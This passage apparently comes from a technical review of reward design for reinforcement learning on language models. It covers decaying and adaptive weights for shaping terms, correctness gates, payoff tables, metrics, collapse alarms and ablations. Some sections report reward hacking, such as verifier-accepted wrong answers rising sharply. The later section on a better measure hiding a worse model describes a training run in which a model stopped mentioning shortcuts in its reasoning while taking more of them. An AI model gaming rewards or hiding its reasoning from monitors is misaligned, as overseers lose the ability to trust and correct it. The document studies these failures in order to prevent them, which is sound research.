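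Decaying the weight brought the three shorter task types back to about the level of outcome-only training (an average of 0.568 against 0.559). The main gain was on Fine Cut, where rollouts last about 65 turns under outcome-only training. The judge rated 17% of the turns in the untrained model's attempts as good and 36% as bad. An outcome reward pushes all the turns in a rollout in the same direction, whereas the process reward can treat good and bad turns differently.

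Zhao and colleagues chose the decay window after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, which gave the schedule an advantage. They also trained each version only once. The difference in truncation is too large to doubt, but the Fine Cut gain is less certain because it is based on 26 test tasks.

### When the weight fades but the push doesn't

Wang tried a similar withdrawal in the Dark Room study, with much less success. In one run, the prediction reward's weight fell from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve over all of training. The model began to decline around step 57, when the weight was still 0.068, and its success rate reached zero by about step 85. The weight was below 0.01 for roughly the last 30 steps, but the model did not recover.

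A faster cosine decay worked better. With a fixed weight, the 4-billion-parameter model had improved at first, reaching 34.4% at step 25, then begun to decline around step 45. When the decay finished during the early gains, training did not collapse, and the model ended at 40.1%. The matching run without the prediction reward ended at 49.5%, although other baseline runs ranged from 39.1% to 51.6%. Removing the prediction reward early therefore prevented the collapse, but the results show no lasting benefit from having used it.

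The two studies applied the weight at different points in the calculation. Zhao and colleagues normalized the process score, then multiplied it by the weight without normalizing again, so a weight of 0.0625 left one eighth of the original push. Wang applied the weight before normalizing, so in groups where every attempt fails, the push can stay at full strength until the weight is almost zero.

A reward whose weight shrinks during training can therefore lose its influence on problems the model sometimes solves but keep it on problems the model never solves. To avoid this, a designer can apply the weight after normalization, stop dividing by the standard deviation, or apply the reward only to correct answers.

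### Adding pressure late

Some reward terms are better added once the model is competent. Rewarding brevity or agreement before the model has found the right answers can favour short or repeated errors. Models trained with KARL, the abstention method whose first stage trains partly on plain correctness, got more questions right than models trained with the same abstention rule from the start.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, increase the pressure on correctness itself. They train a model to transcribe text, tables and formulas from document images, with a reward M between 0 and 1 for similarity to a reference. As the model improves, most responses score close to 1 and become hard to tell apart. DocPO therefore uses Mᵞ as the reward, with

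γ = 1 + 8 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where t is the training step and τ sets the pace. The exponent starts at 1 and rises towards 9. For three responses with similarities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, the advantages are −1.41, +0.58 and +0.83 at γ = 1. At γ = 9 they are −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12, so the best response stands out much more from the second best.

On table recognition, DocPO scored 93.0 with the rising exponent, compared with 91.7 without an exponent and 91.9 to 92.3 with fixed exponents of 2, 4 and 8. DocPO also shortens τ when recent rewards vary a lot relative to their average, but it still scored 92.7 without this adjustment. The gradual rise seems to help, though the differences are modest.

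DocPO can't raise the weight of consistency on wrong answers because it has no consistency term, and its exponent never changes which response is closer to the reference. A designer who applied the exponent to a sum of correctness and consistency would lose that protection. The exponent also has no effect on a 0/1 check, since 0 and 1 stay the same at any power.

A consistency bonus needs a correctness gate even if it is added only after average accuracy is high. A model with 80% accuracy may be right every time on most questions and wrong almost every time on the rest, and an ungated bonus would reward its repeated mistakes on those questions.

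### Weights that follow the batch

Other methods reset the weights from statistics of the current batch. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, train models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They reward code for having the right format, compiling and being convertible into a circuit, and set the weight of each of these terms from

1 − share of responses that earn it

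A moving average smooths the result. If 30% of responses compile, the weight moves towards 0.7, and if 95% do, it moves towards 0.05. Chen and colleagues apply these weights after normalizing each reward separately, so a smaller weight does reduce that reward's effect on training. The reward for working code has a fixed weight, and only working code can earn rewards for low power use, short delay or small area.

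ChipSeek's circuits had a lower energy-delay product than GRPO's (0.77 against 0.85), which means they were more efficient. But ChipSeek changed both the normalization and the weights, and Chen and colleagues did not test the weight schedule on its own.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the most weight to the reward that varies most relative to its mean. Its method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, divides each reward's standard deviation over the batch by its mean, then weights each reward by its share of the sum of these ratios. For a 0/1 reward that a fraction p of responses earn, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half the responses earn the reward and 3 when a tenth do.

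The next table applies both rules to an ungated consistency reward of 0 or 1. The ChipSeek column shows the value its moving average approaches, and the SAW column shows consistency's share when correctness is the only other reward.

| Correct answers | Consistent answers | Consistency weight, ChipSeek rule | Consistency weight, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
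| 60% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

ChipSeek's rule doesn't account for correctness, so it gives consistency a high weight whenever the model's answers disagree, even if they are all wrong. The weight falls once the answers agree, but by then the model may be repeating the same wrong answer.

SAW gives consistency all the weight when every answer is wrong, because the correctness reward is then always zero and has no variation. A single right answer among 1,000 would move 95% of the weight back to correctness. SAW can also violate the ranking bound, as in the third row, where a consistent wrong answer receives 0.79 and an inconsistent right answer receives 0.21. He et al. let the designer multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the weights still change with every batch, so the designer would also need to cap them.

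SAW's benefits were small. It raised accuracy on a tool-calling test by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and two training algorithms. It raised summary scores, out of 20, by 0.6 points with GRPO and 0.3 with GDPO, but the same judge model produced both the training rewards and the test scores. Every experiment combined only two rewards.

He and colleagues also tested gradient-based weighting, a method from Lu and colleagues. It calculates a separate update direction for each reward and gives more weight to rewards whose directions agree with the overall update. On the tool-calling test, it helped in three of four comparisons but reduced the larger model's accuracy under GRPO from 36.3% to 35.6%. It also lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%, while SAW added less than 3%. Gradient-based weighting can also favour consistency on wrong answers, because if no answer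 in the batch is right, correctness has no update direction and the overall update comes from the other terms.

A correctness gate makes all these adaptive rules safer because it withholds the consistency bonus from wrong answers. The weight on consistency may still rise while most answers are wrong, but only correct answers can receive the bonus.

### A default, and when to depart from it

The most defensible default is to gate bonuses on correctness, so that only correct answers earn them, and to keep their weights small and constant, with a total of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 of the reward for a correct answer. A constant weight can't replace the gate, and the version of Verma's search agent with a constant gate did worst among the structural changes. None of the experiments above compares a schedule of changing weights against a small, constant, gated bonus, so there is little reason to start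 with anything more complicated.

One reason to depart from the default is that nearly every group fails and accuracy isn't improving. The model then needs temporary help that provides information about the task, such as a teacher, hints or worked examples. Giving layout or consistency more weight in the reward would not supply that information. It is better to end the help when the model reaches a chosen success rate than at a fixed step, because the right step varied between tasks in Huang and colleagues' runs.

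The problem is more urgent if the shaping score rises while accuracy on held-out problems or the share of completed tasks falls. The designer should then set the term's weight to zero immediately and restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline. Reducing the weight gradually instead is risky, because Wang's model collapsed during a gradual reduction.

If nearly all answers are right but a gated quality, such as brevity, is still poor, the designer can raise that quality's weight in small steps and check accuracy after each one. The designer can also try removing a bonus that nearly all responses already earn, and restore it only if the behaviour it rewarded becomes less common.

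## Testing a reward before and during training

A designer can find many faults in a reward by arithmetic before training starts. The arithmetic should cover the complete reward, because terms that are sensible separately can interact badly. Other faults depend on what the model learns, and finding them requires metrics separate from the reward.

### Writing a payoff table

Consider a first draft of a reward for answering questions. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let k be 1 if the answer stays the same when the options are reordered, f be 1 if the response uses the required tags, and q be the stated confidence. An answer earns

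c + 0.1ck + 0.1f − 2(q − c)²

and an abstention earns 0. If the response states no confidence, the program skips the last term. The draft gates consistency on correctness and keeps both bonuses small, so it looks reasonable.

The table ranks nine responses from best to worst, as a designer might. All the answers use the tags, and the right ones stay right after reordering, except in the second row. A wrong answer with no stated confidence comes last because a reader would assume it is right.

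| Response | Draft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Right, confidence 0.9, no tags, fails reordering | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Right, confidence 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Right, no confidence stated | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, confidence 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −1.52 | −0.81 |
| Wrong, no confidence stated | 0.10 | −1.00 |

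Under the draft, the worse response earns more in 12 of the 36 possible pairs:

- Leaving out the confidence accounts for seven. A right answer without it beats all three right answers that state one. A wrong answer without it beats an abstention, a right answer at 0.2, and wrong answers at 0.2 and 0.9.
- A right answer at 0.2 also earns less than an abstention and less than a wrong answer at 0 or 0.2.
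- Wrong answers at 0 and 0.2 earn more than an abstention, because the tags are worth 0.1.

Four changes repair these. A missing confidence now costs the full penalty of 1. The weight on the confidence term drops from 2 to 1, the largest value at which Tan and colleagues found the Brier score safe to combine with a correctness reward of 1. Format counts only for right answers, and an abstention earns 0.15. An answer then earns

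c(1 + 0.1k + 0.1f) − (q − c)²

and all nine responses are in the intended order. A finer table would still contain one reversal, since a right answer with neither bonus and a confidence below 8% earns less than an abstention. That one is acceptable, because a model that unsure should abstain.

The designer also needs the average reward for each way of responding. Here, an honest attempt means one that states its true chance of being right, uses the tags, and passes the reordering check whenever it is right.

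| Way of responding | Draft, 20% chance | Repaired, 20% chance | Draft, 80% chance | Repaired, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Attempt with no confidence stated | 0.32 | −0.76 | 0.98 | −0.04 |
| Deliberate error, confidence 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The draft reward trains the model never to state a confidence. If the designer fixed only that, a deliberate error would still earn more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success, p, was below 45%. This kind of incentive greatly reduced the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' models. Under the repaired reward, an honest attempt averages p² + 0.2p, which equals the 0.15 for abstaining when p = 0.3, so the model should abstain below 30% and answer above it. Without either bonus the threshold is 39%, so the threshold will fall gradually as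 the model learns the tags.

The same formula applies to verifier errors. If the verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers, a model that is always wrong can get an average reward of up to FP² + 0.2FP. This is more than the reward for abstaining when FP is above 30%.

### Passing an all-wrong group through the formula

The payoff table doesn't show the effect of normalization, so the next step is to compute advantages for a few groups that contain no right answer. Each group below has four rollouts, all in tags unless marked otherwise in the table.

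| Group | Draft, GRPO | Repaired, GRPO | Repaired, subtracting the mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four errors at 0.90, one without tags | tags +0.58, no tags −1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Three errors at 0.90, one at 0.91 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.005 and −0.014 |
| Three errors at 0.90, one abstention | −0.58 and +1.73 | −0.58 and +1.73 | −0.24 and +0.72 |

The repair removes the reward for tags on wrong answers, but in the second row, three errors stated with 90% confidence are still substantially reinforced because a fourth is stated with 91%. Subtracting only the mean reduces that reinforcement to almost nothing and keeps a strong preference for abstaining in the third row. Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts honest confidence, so this reward should be used without that step.

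These calculations predict incentives, but the model may not respond to them as expected. Wang registered predictions before the Dark Room runs finished, and some were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that a reward for progress in predicting the next observation would be safe, because it would stop varying once the model predicted perfectly. Prediction accuracy levelled off at about 0.92, so the reward kept varying, and the model completed 28.1% of tasks against a baseline of 49.5%.

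### Logging the terms and checking accuracy

During training, the designer should log each term separately, recording both its raw score and what it contributes to the reward after weighting and gating. The total reward can rise while accuracy falls, even when every bonus is gated. Suppose accuracy under the repaired reward falls from 60% to 55%, while right answers go from earning half of each bonus to earning all of it and the average Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.25. The total then rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

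Developers should then compare each reward term with accuracy on held-out questions. Verma trained a search agent that gained reward while losing accuracy, and advises checking the reward's components first when the two diverge, then auditing the model's behaviour. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on step scores from a process reward model instead of the verifier's reward, the step scores rose quickly while the verifier's reward, which was still logged, stayed nearly flat.

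*Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on the held-out questions against progress on the training reward, so a healthy run follows the diagonal. If the training reward has made 80% of its total improvement and the held-out reward 50%, the gap is 0.3. The paper treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but a model that memorizes its training questions would also produce one.

Held-out accuracy needs a check that is independent of the training verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO training raised the share of test answers that the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting numbers) showed the same pattern. This was a severe test, because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began. As an independent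 check, a person can grade, for example, 200 accepted answers at each major checkpoint.

The held-out set must also be large enough to give reliable results. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500. Wang's 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 32.8% on the small tests run during training and 45.0% on 140 games afterwards, a difference large enough to make a reward that has no effect look like a 12-point improvement.

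### Five measures of how the model is wrong

Accuracy can't show what the remaining errors are like. The next table lists five measures that can, and a fault that each one cannot detect.

| Measure | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers with a high shaping score | Bonus qualities learned without the task | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | Errors stated with assurance | Errors repeated in every sample at modest confidence |
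| Agreement on wrong answers | Fixed misconceptions | High stated confidence in scattered errors |
| Abstention by difficulty | Giving up on questions the model could solve | Deliberate errors at zero confidence |
| Shaping term's share of within-group variance | A small bonus that decides the advantages | Whether the model can exploit the bonus |

**High shaping scores on wrong answers** should be measured before the gate, because the gate sets the score of every wrong answer to zero. Agrawal and colleagues plot a version of this measure for a range of cutoffs, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of one. They count these answers as a share of all responses, which can hide an increase in the share of wrong answers that score well. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while high-scoring wrong answers fall from 12% to 9% of all responses, their share of wrong answers grows from 20%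 to 30%.

An evaluation has to report mean confidence on wrong answers alongside mean confidence on right ones. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 on wrong answers helps users little if confidence on right answers also fell to 0.6. AUROC would show that right and wrong answers are no easier to tell apart by confidence than before.

**Agreement on wrong answers** can be measured as the share of pairs of wrong samples that give the same answer. In the log-sawing example, eight rollouts included four wrong answers of 15 and one of 9. Six of the ten pairs of wrong answers match, so agreement is 60%. The measure is useless for yes/no questions, where any two wrong answers match. It can also rise when the model improves, if training fixes scattered errors but leaves repeated ones. Counting the questions on which at least 90% of samples give the same wrong answer distinguishes this improvement from a growing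 problem, because the count rises only when more questions acquire a fixed error. Agreement across all samples neither isolates wrong answers nor shows whether more questions have acquired a fixed error, and with majority voting it rose much faster than accuracy.

**Abstention by difficulty** requires grouping the questions by how often the starting model solved them and keeping those groups fixed. An overall abstention rate of 20% could come from rates of 0%, 10% and 50% on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, which is sensible, or from 20% on each, which suggests the model abstains at random. Counting wrong answers with near-zero confidence as abstentions also helps.

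**The shaping term's share of variance** can be computed in each group as

variance of the weighted shaping term / (that variance + variance of the correctness reward)

The designer should average this ratio over groups instead of dividing one average variance by the other. Suppose 40% of groups are all wrong and differ only in a bonus of 0.01, while the other groups each have one right answer out of four. The average ratio is about 40%, which matches the share of groups where only the bonus makes rewards differ. Dividing the average variances gives about 0.02%, which makes the bonus look harmless.

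Wang recommends monitoring this kind of share, but the Dark Room runs recorded only batch averages, so nobody has tested it as a warning during training there. A high share doesn't prove harm. Wang's reward for recalling facts varied within groups throughout training, yet the model scored about the same as the baseline on the 140 games (44.3% against 44.1%).

### An early warning of collapse

Wang did test another alarm, which goes off when three conditions hold together:

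1. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, has declined.
2. Its predictions of the next observation are at least 95% accurate.
3. Its attempts last at least 95% of the maximum number of steps.

Wang set the rule's thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then tested the rule, without changing them, on three held-out runs in which the prediction reward had caused a collapse. The rule flagged all three, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. It also flagged one of eleven runs that looked healthy during training, but this may not have been a false alarm, because that run later scored below the baseline on the larger test.

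The conditions have to be combined because each one also occurs in runs that are doing well or have barely started. In one successful run, entropy fell to 0.04 before the share of completed tasks jumped from 28% to 59%. An untrained agent uses nearly all its steps because it rarely finishes a task. A check for low entropy can also miss a collapse, since entropy rose again after the models had collapsed.

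The rule detected only three collapses, and all the runs used one family of models, mostly with a single seed. It also missed a different kind of failure. An 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when Wang replaced the prediction reward with an extra training loss, and its attempts did not lengthen as the third condition requires.

The warning may also come late. If successful attempts take about 20 steps out of 50, the average length reaches 95% of the maximum only when fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds. Wang tested the model every five training steps, so a warning 13 training steps ahead leaves two or three tests at which to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

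A designer could adapt the rule to other tasks by looking for falling entropy, a shaping score near its ceiling and a task measure stuck near its failure value. The designer would need to calibrate the thresholds for these signals on collapsed runs of the new task.

### When a better measure hides a worse model

A measure becomes less trustworthy once training acts on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

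| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

A designer who counted shortcuts by searching the reasoning for them would have reported a large improvement. If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The model had become worse and harder to monitor. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

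Stated confidence could mislead in the same way. A reward that penalizes confident errors acts directly on the confidence the model states, so stated confidence may fall while the model still gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Measuring how often samples agree on a wrong answer would reveal this, provided that no reward term acts on agreement. A designer should therefore keep at least one measure of each fault out of the reward.

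### The ablations a claim needs

A model trained with the repaired reward may beat one trained with ordinary GRPO. To attribute the improvement to the bonuses or the gate, the designer needs runs that change only one part of the reward and keep the data, normalization and training length the same.

| Run | Reward for an answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | c(1 + 0.1k + 0.1f) − (q − c)² | – |
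| No shaping terms | c − (q − c)² | Do the bonuses help at all? |
| No gate | c + 0.1k + 0.1f − (q − c)² | Does the gate matter? |
| Content-free bonus | full reward, with bonuses shuffled among the right answers in each group | Does it matter what the bonuses reward? |

**The run without shaping terms** must keep every other change. On the 140 games, Wang's model beat ordinary GRPO by 15 points when Wang only removed the division by the standard deviation, and by ten points when Wang also added the prediction reward. Comparing only the second model with ordinary GRPO would make the prediction reward look helpful.

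In the run without the gate, developers should track the five measures as well as accuracy. Developers often add a gate to reduce the share of polished errors, and it can do so without changing average accuracy.

**The content-free bonus** works like a placebo in a drug trial. Shuffling the bonuses within a group keeps their size and spread but breaks their link to the responses that earned them. Wang's experiments with an extra training loss show why this control matters. Training the model to write predictions raised its score, but not because of what the predictions said. Correct predictions gave 68.6%, predictions shuffled between situations gave 81.4%, and random words gave 87.1%. With another seed, correct predictions gave 57.9% and shuffled ones 67.9%. Without these comparisons, the gain from correct predictions would have suggested that the model had learned how its surroundings worked.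 The control is especially useful for Qwen models, which can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness.

Testing a reward requires several seeds because some failures appear in only some runs. With the same training loss, Wang's 8-billion-parameter model fell to zero in two of three seeds and reached 85.0% in the third, its best result with correct predictions. If a reward makes a third of runs collapse, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all look healthy. Even ten healthy runs cannot rule out a collapse rate of up to 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

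*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the share of seeds whose runs end up hacking, and performance with the loophole disabled. It counts a run as hacked if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if accuracy falls below half the starting model's. Runs have to be long enough to catch hacking that starts late, since the start time varies by seed.

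**Tests outside the training data** can show that a gain is smaller than it seemed, even if it passed every other check. Dropping the division raised Wang's baseline by 15 points on familiar kinds of household layout (42.9% to 57.9%) but by about two on unseen ones (42.1% to 44.3%). For a reward that includes confidence and abstention, these tests should cover subjects the model didn't train on and questions that have no answer, because a model can become well calibrated on one dataset and remain overconfident on another.
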